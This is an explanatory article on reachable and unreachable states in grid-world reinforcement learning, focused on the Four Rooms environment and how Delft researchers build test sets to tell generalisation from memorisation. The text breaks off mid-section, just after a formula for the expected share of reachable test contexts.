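# Reachable and Unreachable States in Grid-World Reinforcement Learning: Testing Whether Agents Generalise or Memorise

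## What are grid-worlds, and how are agents trained and tested in them?

A grid-world is a small simulated environment made of square cells. Some cells are walls and the rest are open floor, and a program called the agent moves from cell to cell, usually towards a goal. Grid-worlds have long been used to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their main advantage is that, in a small enough grid, a researcher can list every situation the agent could face, work out the best move in each, and compare the agent's moves with the best ones. This is rarely possible with a video game or a robot.

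Grid-worlds are a good place to study the old worry that a trained agent that does well may have memorised the places where it practised, rather than learned something general about finding its way.

### Four Rooms

Four Rooms is a grid-world of four rooms connected by doorways, in which the agent must reach a goal cell. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used an early version in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Their agent could choose to move up, down, left or right. It went in the chosen direction with probability 2/3, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. The walls never changed, and the goal stayed in the same place throughout each experiment.

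The version of Four Rooms in common use today is part of Minigrid, a public collection of grid-worlds. Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Four Rooms*, describes a maze with four gaps in its inner walls, in which the agent and the goal each start at a random position. Minigrid has seven actions, but four of them do nothing in this maze.

Much of the work on reachable and unreachable states comes from a group at Delft University of Technology, which simplified the game further. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) kept only the three useful actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. The agent always faces in some direction, so it must turn twice before it can go back the way it came. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, whereas the default Minigrid reward shrinks the longer the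 agent takes. They also shrank the grid from 19 cells across to 9, so that each room measures 3 by 3. The default agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of cells, but theirs sees the whole grid through four 9 by 9 maps, centred on itself, which mark its own cell, the cell in front of it, the walls and the goal.

An episode is one attempt at the game, from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, a later Delft study by Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), limits each episode to 100 steps.

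### States, policies and values

A state is everything that determines what happens next and what earns a reward. For Sutton and his co-authors, the agent's cell was the whole state, because nothing else varied within an experiment. In the Delft version, the state has to include the agent's position and direction, the goal, and the layout, meaning the arrangement of walls and doorways. The goal and layout matter because an agent in the same cell, facing the same way, may need to turn left in one episode and right in the next if a doorway or the goal has moved. If a single doorway shifts by one cell, every state in the game becomes a different state, even if the agent hasn't moved.

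The standard formal description of such a game is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, R, p_0, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, $R$ gives the reward, and $p_0$ is the distribution of each episode's first state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

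A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Four Rooms has only one reward, so discounting makes the return higher the sooner the agent collects it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Delft setting, a route of ten actions gives a return of $0.99^9$, or about 0.91, and a route of thirty gives about 0.75. The 2023 paper reports scores without the discount, so the average return is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

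The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ after that. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible return, and its Q-values, written $Q^*$, are enough to play perfectly: in each state, take the action with the largest one. When transitions are certain, as in this version of the game, they satisfy the Bellman equation,

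$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The best return available from here is the reward for the next step plus the discounted best return available from there.

### How an agent learns

A new agent knows none of these values and has to learn them by trying actions. It also has to keep trying actions that look bad, because its early estimates may be wrong. This is called exploration, and the simplest method is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the one it currently rates best. In the 2023 experiments, $\epsilon$ starts at 1, so the agent acts entirely at random, and falls to 0.01 during training.

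Epsilon-greedy does not track which actions the agent has already tried. A second method adds a bonus to the reward for rarely tried actions. A common choice is $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. An action tried four times in a state gets a bonus of 0.5, and one tried a hundred times gets 0.1. A coefficient scales the bonus relative to the real reward.

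Two learning algorithms recur in this research. The first is DQN (deep Q-network), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN trains a neural network to predict Q-values. Each step of play yields a transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The algorithm stores transitions in a replay buffer, usually of fixed size, where new transitions replace the oldest, and trains on random samples from it. For each sampled transition, it computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using a slightly out-of-date copy of the network for stability, and adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the result. Schaul, Quan and colleagues, in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), trace replay to work by Lin in 1992 and give two reasons for using it: mixing old and new experience breaks up the strong correlation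 between consecutive transitions, and a rare event can be used for more than one update.

The second algorithm is PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO adjusts the policy directly. It lets the agent play for a while, then estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average in that state. This difference is the action's advantage. PPO then makes the better actions more likely. To keep one lucky batch from damaging the policy, PPO "clips" the update. Once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the direction the update favours (20 per cent in the Delft runs), moving it further brings no gain.

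DQN can learn from old data, while PPO mostly cannot, so textbooks call DQN an off-policy algorithm and PPO an on-policy one. DQN's buffer stores transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. These records stay true as the agent changes, and DQN re-estimates the best continuation each time it samples one. PPO relies on advantages, which measure how well an action worked out given how the agent behaved afterwards, so they become outdated once the policy changes. Each round of PPO therefore starts by collecting a new batch with the current policy, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out in its step-by-step account. In the 2024 Delft experiments on Four Rooms, PPO trained on each batch of 12,800 steps five times before collecting another, while DQN kept a buffer of 500,000.

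As a PPO agent improves, its training data narrows to the routes it now tends to take, while a DQN agent can keep training on its early mistakes and detours for as long as they stay in the replay buffer.

### Lookup tables and neural networks

Q-values can also be stored in a table instead of a neural network. This older method uses one row for each state and one column for each action, and a laptop could easily hold the table for a game this small. The 9 by 9 grid has 36 room cells and four doorways, and the agent can face four ways in each, which makes 160 positions for any one layout and goal. If each of the four inner walls is three cells long and has one gap, there are $3^4 = 81$ layouts. With 36 possible places for the goal, the game has a little under half a million states.

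The table is hard to fill because a lookup-table agent learns each row separately, without changing the others. An agent trained in a single layout with a single goal can fill at most 160 rows. All the other rows keep their initial values, including those for a layout that differs by one doorway and that a person would find nearly identical.

Unlike a table, which keeps a separate row for each state, a neural network computes every Q-value from the same weights, so a correction in one state shifts its predictions in many others. As Weltevrede and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, this is how DQN can learn in environments with too many states to visit. It is also the only reason to hope that an agent will behave sensibly in a state it has never met, but it doesn't guarantee that. The shift can be in the wrong direction, and a large enough network can fit its training states individually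 and end up behaving much like a table. An agent's behaviour on the training layouts doesn't show whether it has generalised or memorised.

### Training contexts and test contexts

To find out whether an agent generalises or memorises, researchers train it on some versions of a game and test it on others. They model this setup as a contextual Markov decision process, an MDP whose states split into two parts, $S = S' \times C$. The context, $C$, is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. In the Delft papers on Four Rooms, the context consists of the layout, the goal location, and the agent's starting position and direction; some papers use the word "task" instead of "context". The agent's view of the grid at the first step shows the walls, the goal and where it stands, so it does not need to be told the context separately.

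*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this tool to define zero-shot policy transfer. The agent trains on a set of contexts $C_{train}$, and its score is the return it earns on a set $C_{test}$ without further learning. In the Delft papers, the two sets also share no contexts and come from the same distribution, so the agent is tested on new layouts that are similar to those it trained on.

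Holding contexts back for testing is basic practice in most of machine learning, but reinforcement learning researchers adopted it late. Kirk and colleagues complain that much research still tested agents in the exact environment they had trained in, as with the popular Atari games, and that the resulting policies often failed after slight changes. Researchers who do hold something back often choose a set of random seeds, the numbers a program uses to generate levels. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range. Minigrid users commonly train on everything except a few held-out seeds. Kirk and colleagues think the Minigrid protocol should be the minimum standard throughout the field, but they consider it a weak test of generalisation that checks for little beyond memorising.

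Alongside the test return, papers often report the gap between training and test:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{train}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{test}}),$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the expected return of the policy on the contexts in question. A small gap looks like good generalisation, and sometimes it is. But an agent that moves at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. An agent that reaches the goal in every training episode and in 80 per cent of test episodes has a gap of 0.2, and anyone would prefer it. The survey's advice is to judge by test return first and use the gap as a supplement.

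The reader can't tell from either number how the test contexts differ from the training ones. When the contexts are generated from seeds, the researcher may not know either, because a seed alone doesn't show what it will change. Two seeds may produce different walls, or the same walls and goal with a different starting position for the agent.

Suppose an agent trains in one layout, always starting in the bottom-left room, with the goal in the top right. One test keeps the walls and the goal but starts the agent in the top-left room. Another keeps the original start but moves a doorway by one cell. Both tests count as held out because their contexts are new, and a results table would list the two scores in the same column. But the agent could have entered the top-left room during training, with the same walls and goal, and an agent that stores its moves in a lookup table would already have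 the right ones if it had explored enough. It could not have practised any situation in the second test, because exploring cannot move a doorway. A good or bad score may therefore show different things about what the agent has learned, depending on the test.

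## What makes a state reachable or unreachable?

An agent that trains in one layout can walk into any of its rooms, but it can't move a doorway. Weltevrede and colleagues turned this difference into a definition in their 2023 paper. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions, begun from one of the training start states, has a non-zero probability of ending there. They write $S_r$ for the set of reachable states. In symbols,

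$$S_r = \{\, s \in S : \Pr(s_k = s \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{k-1}) > 0 \ \text{ for some } s_0 \in S_0^{train} \text{ and some } a_0, \dots, a_{k-1} \,\}$$

where $S_0^{train}$ is the set of training start states. The number of actions, $k$, may be zero, so the start states are themselves reachable. Every other valid state of the environment is unreachable.

Whether a state is reachable depends only on the environment and the training start states, not on the learning algorithm, the agent's policy or the length of training. The same paper equivalently defines a state as reachable if at least one policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training. An agent that moves at random has a non-zero probability of taking any finite sequence of actions, so $S_r$ is also the set of states that a random agent could visit.

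It follows that no action leads out of $S_r$. Suppose that one sequence of actions leads from a training start to state $s$ with probability 0.5, and that a second sequence leads from $s$ to $s'$ with probability 0.1. An agent that performs one and then the other arrives in $s'$ with probability at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so $s'$ is reachable too. In general, for a first sequence $\mathbf{a}$ and a second sequence $\mathbf{b}$,

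$$\Pr(s' \mid s_0, \mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}) \;\ge\; \Pr(s \mid s_0, \mathbf{a}) \, \Pr(s' \mid s, \mathbf{b}) \;>\; 0.$$

We can multiply the two probabilities because, by the Markov property, what happens after $s$ does not depend on how the agent got there. The product is a lower bound because the same actions might also lead to $s'$ through another state.

This property, closure, lets a researcher classify test episodes by their first state alone. If an episode starts in a reachable state, every later state is also reachable, whatever the agent does. An agent that plays optimally throughout $S_r$ is therefore certain to do well on reachable tests.

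### Contexts as start states

The definition is about start states, but researchers choose training and test sets by context, and a context can determine the rewards, the transitions and what the agent observes, as well as where an episode begins. Weltevrede and colleagues explain why a context in a game like Four Rooms still amounts to a start state in an appendix to *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*.

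Their argument needs one assumption. Write $\phi(s)$ for what the agent observes in state $s$. The observation must contain everything that affects the reward and the next state:

$$R(s,a) = R(\phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad T(s,a) = T(\phi(s),a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The Delft version of Four Rooms meets this condition, because the agent's maps show its position and direction, the walls and the goal. By assumption, any part of the context that affects play, such as the position of a doorway, must appear in the observation. The environment draws the context before the first step and keeps it fixed throughout the episode, so the doorway must already appear in the first observation, $\phi(s_0)$.

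The next step is to drop the context and treat the observations themselves as the states of one large MDP, with the same rules in every episode. A rule such as "in layout 12, an agent in this cell cannot go forward" becomes "if the map shows a wall in front of the agent, going forward leaves it where it is". The context now only decides which state comes first. With $n$ equally likely training contexts, $c_1$ to $c_n$, the chance that an episode starts in a given state $x$ is an average over the contexts:

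$$\Pr(\text{start in } x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{start in } x \mid c_i).$$

Generalising to new contexts now means generalising to new start states. This is no easier, because the states still include all the variation in walls and goals.

Without this step, the definition would be useless. In Four Rooms, the context includes the agent's starting position, which no action can change. If every state were labelled with its full context, episodes with different starting positions could never share a state, and every held-out context would be unreachable. But the observation shows where the agent is, not where it started. An agent that walks from the bottom-left room to the top-left one is therefore in the same state as an agent that starts there, provided the walls and the goal are the same.

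An observation can also contain more than the agent needs. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) count a context with a new background colour as unreachable, because no action can change the background. The colour doesn't affect movement or reward, but it is part of the neural network's input and may affect the network's output, so it belongs to the state when judging reachability.

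### Counting the states of Four Rooms

Four Rooms can be seen as one large MDP whose states form separate groups, one for each combination of layout and goal. The agent can walk and turn anywhere within its group, but it can't reach another because it can't move a doorway or the goal. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore treat two states in the game as reachable from one another if and only if they share both layout and goal.

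In the 2023 paper's 9 by 9 grid, each island has the 160 states counted earlier. Four of these are in the goal cell, where the episode ends, so the other 39 cells have 39 × 4 = 156 non-terminal states. The agents trained from 40 start states. Training can reach 40 × 156 = 6,240 non-terminal states if each start state is on a different island, and fewer if some share an island.

If each inner wall has one doorway and goals appear only in rooms, the 81 layouts and 36 goal cells counted earlier make 81 × 36 = 2,916 islands, with 454,896 non-terminal states in all. Training reaches at most 1.4 per cent of them. The rest are ordinary positions in ordinary games of Four Rooms, and no amount of exploring in the training contexts would lead to any of them. (The figure of 81 layouts applies only to this grid. The unreachable test set in *Training on Irrelevant States* has 200 different doorway arrangements,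 so that version of the game must allow more.)

Some unreachable states consist entirely of familiar parts. Suppose training includes layout A with the goal in the top-left corner and layout B with the goal in the bottom-right corner. Layout A with the goal in the bottom-right corner is unreachable, even though the agent has seen both the layout and the goal position. A lookup-table agent can't use either experience here, because it has never filled in the rows for that combination.

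The rule about islands has a small exception. A room's two doorways may both open on to the same corner cell. If the goal is in that cell, an agent entering through either doorway ends the episode at once and can never reach the room's other eight cells. An agent that starts outside the room can then reach 31 × 4 = 124 states, and one that starts inside can reach only 32. On the assumptions above, this happens on 36 of the 2,916 islands, too few to affect the estimate. In these cases, a state inside the room and a state outside it share a layout and a goal, but neither can be reached from the other, so the rule only approximates the definition.

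### Reachable does not mean visited

A trained agent may never have visited most reachable states. If a good route to the goal took ten actions on average, an agent following its own policy from the 40 training starts would pass through about 400 of the 6,240 reachable states, or 6 per cent. It may or may not have visited the others while exploring. The 2023 agents trained for 500,000 steps, an average of about 80 per reachable state, but the visits are uneven because an agent that has found a good route keeps using it.

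Five years before the Delft definition, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished what an agent does from what it could do, partly for practical reasons. Someone evaluating another company's agent may have access to the training environment but not the training records, and so can work out which states the agent could have visited but not which ones it did.

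They divide the valid states of an environment into three sets, using a small positive threshold $\alpha$, and give a name to good performance on each:

| Set | States in the set | Good performance |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The agent meets them with probability above $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy from a training start | Repetition |
| Off-policy | The agent's own policy does not meet them with probability above $\alpha$, but some other policy would | Interpolation |
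| Unreachable | No policy meets them with probability above $\alpha$ | Extrapolation |

When $\alpha$ is zero, the first two sets together make up $S_r$. The names interpolation and extrapolation come from prediction problems, where they mean estimating between and beyond known data points. The analogy is loose because an unreachable state may differ from a familiar one by a single doorway, while an off-policy state may be on the far side of the grid from anywhere the agent normally goes.

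Witty and colleagues illustrate the three sets with a grid in which the agent moves one column right at every step and either stays in its row or moves up or down one row. It always starts in the same cell and earns a reward of 1 at the goal. After $k$ moves the agent is $k$ columns to the right of its start and at most $k$ rows above or below it, so the cells it can reach form a widening wedge. For example, it can reach the cell three columns across and three rows up, which is on the edge of the wedge, but not the cell two columns across and three rows up.

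Three regions of this grid are unreachable: the upper left corner, the lower left corner, and another patch in the lower left, beyond a wall. The wall makes that patch unreachable because the agent can enter a cell only from three cells in the column to its left. If each of those three is either a wall or itself unreachable, the agent can't enter the cell.

The cells on the agent's usual path are on-policy, and the rest of the wedge is off-policy. With enough exploration, a lookup-table agent could visit every cell in the wedge and learn the best move in each. It would then pass the tests for repetition and interpolation, although, as Witty and colleagues remark, most observers would not say that it generalises. Only the test for extrapolation would reveal that its table still holds the initial values for the unreachable corners.

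An agent can still play from an unreachable cell. If it starts in the upper left corner, for example, it can get to the goal. Witty and colleagues count something as a state only if the environment's transition function is defined for it. A screen of random pixels is not a state of a video game, even an unreachable one, because the game has no rule for what would happen next, and nobody would expect an agent to handle it.

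### Hard cases

Reachability is simple in Four Rooms because the agent can always go back the way it came, at least until it reaches the goal. Where some moves are one-way, the agent may be able to get from one state to another but not back. If training in the right-moving grid began in the fifth column, the first four columns would be unreachable, even though an agent that started in them could reach the fifth. A test state near the right-hand edge would be reachable, but an agent that started there would pass through very little of $S_r$.

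One-way moves also allow an unreachable state to lead back into $S_r$, since closure rules out leaving the set but not entering it. For example, from the cell two columns across and three rows up, just outside the wedge, the move right and up keeps the agent outside, but either of the other two moves brings it in if there are no walls nearby. A lookup-table agent that chooses at random in this unfamiliar cell has a two in three chance of reaching a familiar state on the next step, and from there it can play perfectly. Witty and colleagues accept that their test episodes may return to familiar states. The Delft group leaves such environments out of its analysis and assumes that an episode that starts in an unreachable state never enters $S_r$. Where that assumption fails, an unreachable start guarantees only that the first decision is new, and a good score may owe little to generalisation.

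If the agent can undo every move, no unreachable state can lead into $S_r$. An agent that could walk from such a state into $S_r$ could also walk back, so the state would be reachable.

In some games, an agent can reach a new layout. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes manipulate its environment until it resembles another context. For example, in a grid with blocks that the agent can push, it can reach some new arrangements of blocks. It may not be able to return to the earlier arrangement, because a block in a corner usually can't be moved out.

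#### Randomness and time limits

Suppose that at every step each doorway and the goal had a one in a billion chance of moving to a random new place. Under the Delft definition, every layout and every goal would be reachable, because even an agent that only turned left would have some probability of ending up in any of them. No agent would learn anything from these rare changes. A threshold such as $\alpha$ solves the problem by classifying such states as unreachable.

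Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar threshold in a theory of how to explore efficiently. They call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if

$$\max_{\pi} P_h^{\pi}(s) \ge \delta,$$

that is, if the policy best suited to finding it gets there at that step with probability at least $\delta$. In their toy example, the agent can never get to one of five states and can get to another with a probability of one in a million at best. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, both are insignificant. The Delft definition separates them: the first is unreachable and the second reachable, although an agent doing its best to find it would need a million episodes on average to see it once. The idea is still in use. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) applies a threshold of this kind to combinations of state,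 action and step.

Jin and colleagues can ignore insignificant states because these states hardly affect the return from the normal start. An agent that plays terribly in a situation it meets once in a million episodes loses almost no return on average. This reasoning doesn't apply to testing on new contexts, because a test can start every episode in that situation.

A threshold also means that the reachable set may not be closed under the agent's moves. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the agent can get to $s$ with probability 0.02 at best and from there to $s'$ with probability 0.1. If there is no other way to $s'$, its probability is 0.002, so $s$ is reachable and $s'$ isn't. A test episode that starts in $s$ can then move from a reachable state to an unreachable one. I don't see a definition that avoids both problems, but the choice is unimportant for the Delft version of Four Rooms. Its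 moves are deterministic, so with 40 equally likely training starts, any threshold below 1 in 40 gives the same reachable set as no threshold.

A time limit can also make a state unreachable. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent reaches one state in $H$ steps with probability one half, and another in $H+1$ steps with probability one half. If episodes end after $H$ steps, the agent never reaches the second state, although without this limit it would be as likely to reach it as the first.

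Adding the limit to the definition would break closure again, because the step count restarts in each test episode. In a corridor of 150 cells with a limit of 100 steps, an agent that trains from the first cell can reach cell 80 but not the end, although it can reach the end in a test that starts at cell 80. The Delft definition avoids this by setting no limit on the number of actions. In the 9 by 9 Four Rooms grid, a limit of 100 steps would make no difference, since even a route through all 39 cells with a turn before every move takes fewer than 100 actions.

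#### Continuous states

A robot arm can be at any of infinitely many angles, and the probability of stopping at any particular one is usually zero, so applying the definition literally would make almost every state unreachable. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore call a continuous state reachable if some sequence of actions gets arbitrarily close to it. This works when neighbouring states require similar behaviour, but it works less well at a cliff edge, where a tiny difference in position determines whether something falls.

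This version divides the tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots, into two groups. In Reacher, the robot has to bring part of its body to a target. The agent can't move the target, so a context with a new target location is unreachable. Five other tasks also have unreachable contexts. In the remaining tasks, every context is reachable from every other.

#### Partial observation

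When the agent sees only part of the state, a context no longer reduces to a start state. For example, the default Minigrid agent has a 7 by 7 view, so it may start in a layout with a displaced doorway and see nothing unusual. The standard solution is to replace the state with the agent's whole history of observations and actions.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) works out what makes a state reachable or unreachable in a game of hot and cold on an endless grid. The agent never observes its position. After each move, it learns only whether it moved closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). Training episodes start within three steps of the goal, and test episodes start farther out.

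In training, an episode can't open with four warm moves in a row, because the agent would be at the goal by the third, but it easily can in a test that starts ten steps away. A training episode and a test episode may begin with the same warm move, so a history that is reachable in training can lead, during the test, to one that isn't. This means the first observation in such a game isn't enough to classify a test episode as reachable or unreachable. The proof of closure fails here because it assumes that transition probabilities are the same in training and testing. When states are histories, the chance that the next move is warm depends on how far away the goal is likely to be, which depends on where episodes start. Mustakim and Lehnert therefore treat training and testing as two different MDPs.

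#### Changes to the rules

Witty and colleagues distinguish unreachable states from changes to the transition function, which they call transfer. An agent that starts in an unreachable state may later reach states it knows, where what it learned is still correct. If the transition function changes, what it learned may be wrong even in familiar states. For example, if "turn left" began to turn the agent right, a lookup table with perfect values for the old game would fail in states the agent had visited thousands of times.

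Whether a new situation counts as an unreachable state or a transfer problem depends on what the researcher includes in the state. Suppose the floor is slippery in some episodes. If the agent can see the ice, the ice is part of the state, and one transition function covers both kinds of floor. An icy context is then merely unreachable for an agent trained on dry floors. If the agent cannot see the ice, the same action after the same observation has different consequences in different episodes, so the rules seem to the agent to have changed. Kirk and colleagues' framework covers both cases, since the agent may or may not observe the context. Moving a doorway in Four Rooms is like adding visible ice, because it changes where the agent can walk but the map shows the change.

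The researcher also has to decide how broadly to define the environment. For a claim about Amidar, a Pac-Man-like Atari game, Witty and colleagues need a transition function that covers the positions of the player and the enemies. For a claim about Atari games in general, the function would also have to cover things like the paddle in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. Every state in Breakout would then be unreachable for an agent trained only on Amidar.

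## How is a test set split into reachable and unreachable parts?

No action leads out of the reachable set, so a researcher can classify a whole test episode by its first state. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on more Reachable Tasks for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of *Training on Irrelevant States*, use this to define two kinds of test. If $S_0^{test}$ is the set of test start states, then

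$$S_0^{test} \subseteq S_r \ \text{ (reachable generalisation)}, \qquad S_0^{test} \cap S_r = \varnothing \ \text{ (unreachable generalisation)}.$$

An ordinary held-out test set often has some start states in $S_r$ and some outside it. To get a separate score for each kind, a researcher has to sort the states into two groups or build two new test sets.

### Sorting by search

In a small environment, a program can list every reachable state and then look up each test context in the list:

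1. Put the start state of every training context into a set, which will grow into $S_r$, and into a queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue. For each action, work out every next state that has a non-zero probability. Add each one that is not yet in the set to both the set and the end of the queue.
3. Repeat step 2 until the queue is empty. Skip any state in which the episode has ended, since no action follows it.
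4. Look up the start state of each candidate test context. If it is in the set, the context is reachable; otherwise it is unreachable. Throw out any candidate that begins in a training start state, because it isn't new.

Suppose a training episode starts with the agent in the middle of a room, facing right. The three actions lead to the same cell facing up, the same cell facing down, and the next cell facing right. The program adds these three states to the queue, then tries the three actions from each in turn. This is a breadth-first search, which processes all the states one action away before any that are two actions away. The program adds each state to the queue only once, so for the 40 training starts in the 9 by 9 grid it tries at most 6,240 × 3 = 18,720 moves, which is trivial for a laptop.

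The program must compare complete states and nothing else. If the stored state also includes the level's seed or the number of steps taken, test starts will fail to match and reachable contexts will look unreachable. If the stored state leaves out the goal, states with different goals will merge and some unreachable contexts will look reachable.

When a move has a random outcome, the program should read the possible outcomes from the environment's rules wherever it can, because running the simulator can miss some of them. Running it once for each action shows only one outcome, and even repeated runs can miss a rare one. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a hundred runs.

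If some moves are one-way, an episode may start outside $S_r$ and enter it later. A researcher can check for this by running the same search from each unreachable test start to see whether it reaches $S_r$. In Four Rooms, the search never reaches $S_r$ from these starts.

### The shortcut for Four Rooms

The full search is rarely needed in Four Rooms. Weltevrede and colleagues state in *Training on Irrelevant States* that a context is reachable exactly when its layout and goal both match those of the same training context. The researcher therefore lists the pairs of layout and goal used in training and checks whether each test pair is on the list. This check gives the wrong answer only in the rare layouts where the goal blocks the way into a room, which need the full search.

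The same shortcut works in other environments if no action can change certain parts of the state and the agent can move freely among all values of the rest. In Reacher, the fixed part is the target. The shortcut fails where some moves are one-way, as in the grid where the agent can only move right.

*Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL* (Lipinskas, 2024), a Delft bachelor's thesis on agents that learn from recorded play, describes the reachable test set as 40 tasks with layouts from training. Taken literally, this would also include tasks that pair a training layout with a new goal, which are unreachable. Anyone reproducing such a test needs to know whether the goals also came from training.

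### How the Delft group builds its test sets

Sorting randomly generated contexts into reachable and unreachable is inefficient when nearly all of them are of one kind. The Delft group instead edits the training contexts to produce as many of each kind as it wants.

In the 2023 paper, Weltevrede and colleagues started from 40 training start states. They made the reachable test set by changing only the agent's position and direction in each training start. They made the unreachable set by changing only the layout of each start in the reachable set, to one that did not occur in training. They call these the "100% reachable" and "0% reachable" test sets.

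Weltevrede and colleagues published the final version of *Training on Irrelevant States* in the Reinforcement Learning Journal in 2026. It has 200 training contexts, and the reachable set follows the 2023 recipe. For the unreachable set, they took 200 doorway arrangements that did not occur in training and drew a new goal, agent position and direction for each. The 2024 version falls in between:

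| Version | Training contexts | Reachable test set | Unreachable test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 40, one per training context, with a new agent position and direction | 40, one per reachable test context, with a new layout but the same goal, position and direction |
| 2024 | 40 | 120, several per training context, with new positions and directions | 120, on 40 new layouts, each with several new goals and starts |
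| 2026 | 200 | 200, one per training context, with a new agent position and direction | 200, on 200 new layouts, each with one new goal and start |

(For 2024, Weltevrede and colleagues give the size of both test sets as 4 × 40 = 120. Either there were three versions of each or the total was 160.)

The 2023 construction pairs each reachable test context with an unreachable one that has the same agent position, agent direction and goal position. If an agent succeeds in one and fails in the other, the walls must be the cause. The new layout may have confused the agent, or the route may have become longer. Pairing also makes a set of only 40 contexts more informative, because neither set can have easier goals by chance.

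Its weakness is that every unreachable test reuses a training goal. If most of the 40 training goals happened to be in the top right of the grid, an agent that had learned to drift that way would do well on the unreachable set without having learned much about walls. The 2026 construction draws new goals, so this habit would bring no special advantage, and the unreachable score estimates how the agent would do in a typical new game with an unfamiliar layout. However, the reachable and unreachable sets are no longer matched, so comparing them relies on 200 contexts being enough for differences in difficulty to average out.

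Using 200 different layouts also gives more evidence than using 40 layouts several times each. An agent that can't find a particular doorway will probably fail with several goals in that layout, so 120 contexts on 40 layouts give less evidence than 120 independent trials.

Ordinary seeds can't be used to make this split. Minigrid has a tool for replaying a fixed list of seeds, but each seed sets the doorways, the goal and the start together. Weltevrede and colleagues wrote their own version of the environment, in which they can set each of these separately, and published the code.

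### Why tuning needs its own unreachable set

Before the main experiment, researchers usually try many combinations of settings for the learning algorithm and keep the best. For DQN, Weltevrede and colleagues tried three or four values for each of five settings, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations, and trained five agents with each. They chose the combination that did best on a validation set of unreachable contexts. They then trained new agents with different random seeds and tested them on a separate set of unreachable contexts.

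If they had chosen the combination on the test set itself, its score would have been partly luck. Suppose that all 324 combinations had a true success rate of 80 per cent and that each was scored on 200 independent trials. The standard deviation of a score would be about 2.8 percentage points, and the best of the 324 scores would be about 8 points too high on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because different agents tend to fail in the same difficult contexts and because averaging over five agents removes some of the noise. It could still be as large as the difference between two methods.

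The validation contexts need to be unreachable because an agent that explores widely and memorises what it finds can do very well on reachable ones. Tuning on reachable contexts could therefore select for memorising. But settings tuned on unreachable contexts may not be the best for the reachable set, which could narrow the gap between the reachable and unreachable scores.

The validation set must also have different layouts from the test set, but the 9 by 9 grid allows only 81 layouts. Lipinskas trained on 40 and tested on another 40, which left one for validation. Any larger validation set had to come out of the training layouts. Lipinskas found the scores on such a small set too erratic to use, and tuned on the full training set instead. This keeps the test layouts out of tuning, but it selects the settings that best fit the training tasks, and those may favour memorising. A larger grid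 with one doorway in each of four five-cell inner walls allows $5^4 = 625$ layouts, enough for 200 each in training, validation and testing.

The random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data, also adds chance variation to the results. *Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarazona Rodriguez, 2024), another Delft thesis on the same environment, included the seed among the settings in its tuning search. The seed mattered more than any other setting, with a relative importance of 0.45 for one learning algorithm and 0.89 for the other, so a setting that performs best on one seed may do so only because of that seed.

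### What happens when contexts are held out at random

Most researchers generate some contexts for training and others for testing, instead of editing them in this way. The proportion of reachable contexts then depends on how many they generate.

The 9 by 9 grid has 2,916 pairs of layout and goal. Assume that all are equally likely, and that the researcher draws $n$ training contexts at random. A random test context is unreachable only if every one of the $n$ draws missed its pair, and each draw misses it with probability 2,915/2,916. The expected share of reachable test contexts is therefore

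$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2916}\right)^{n}.$$

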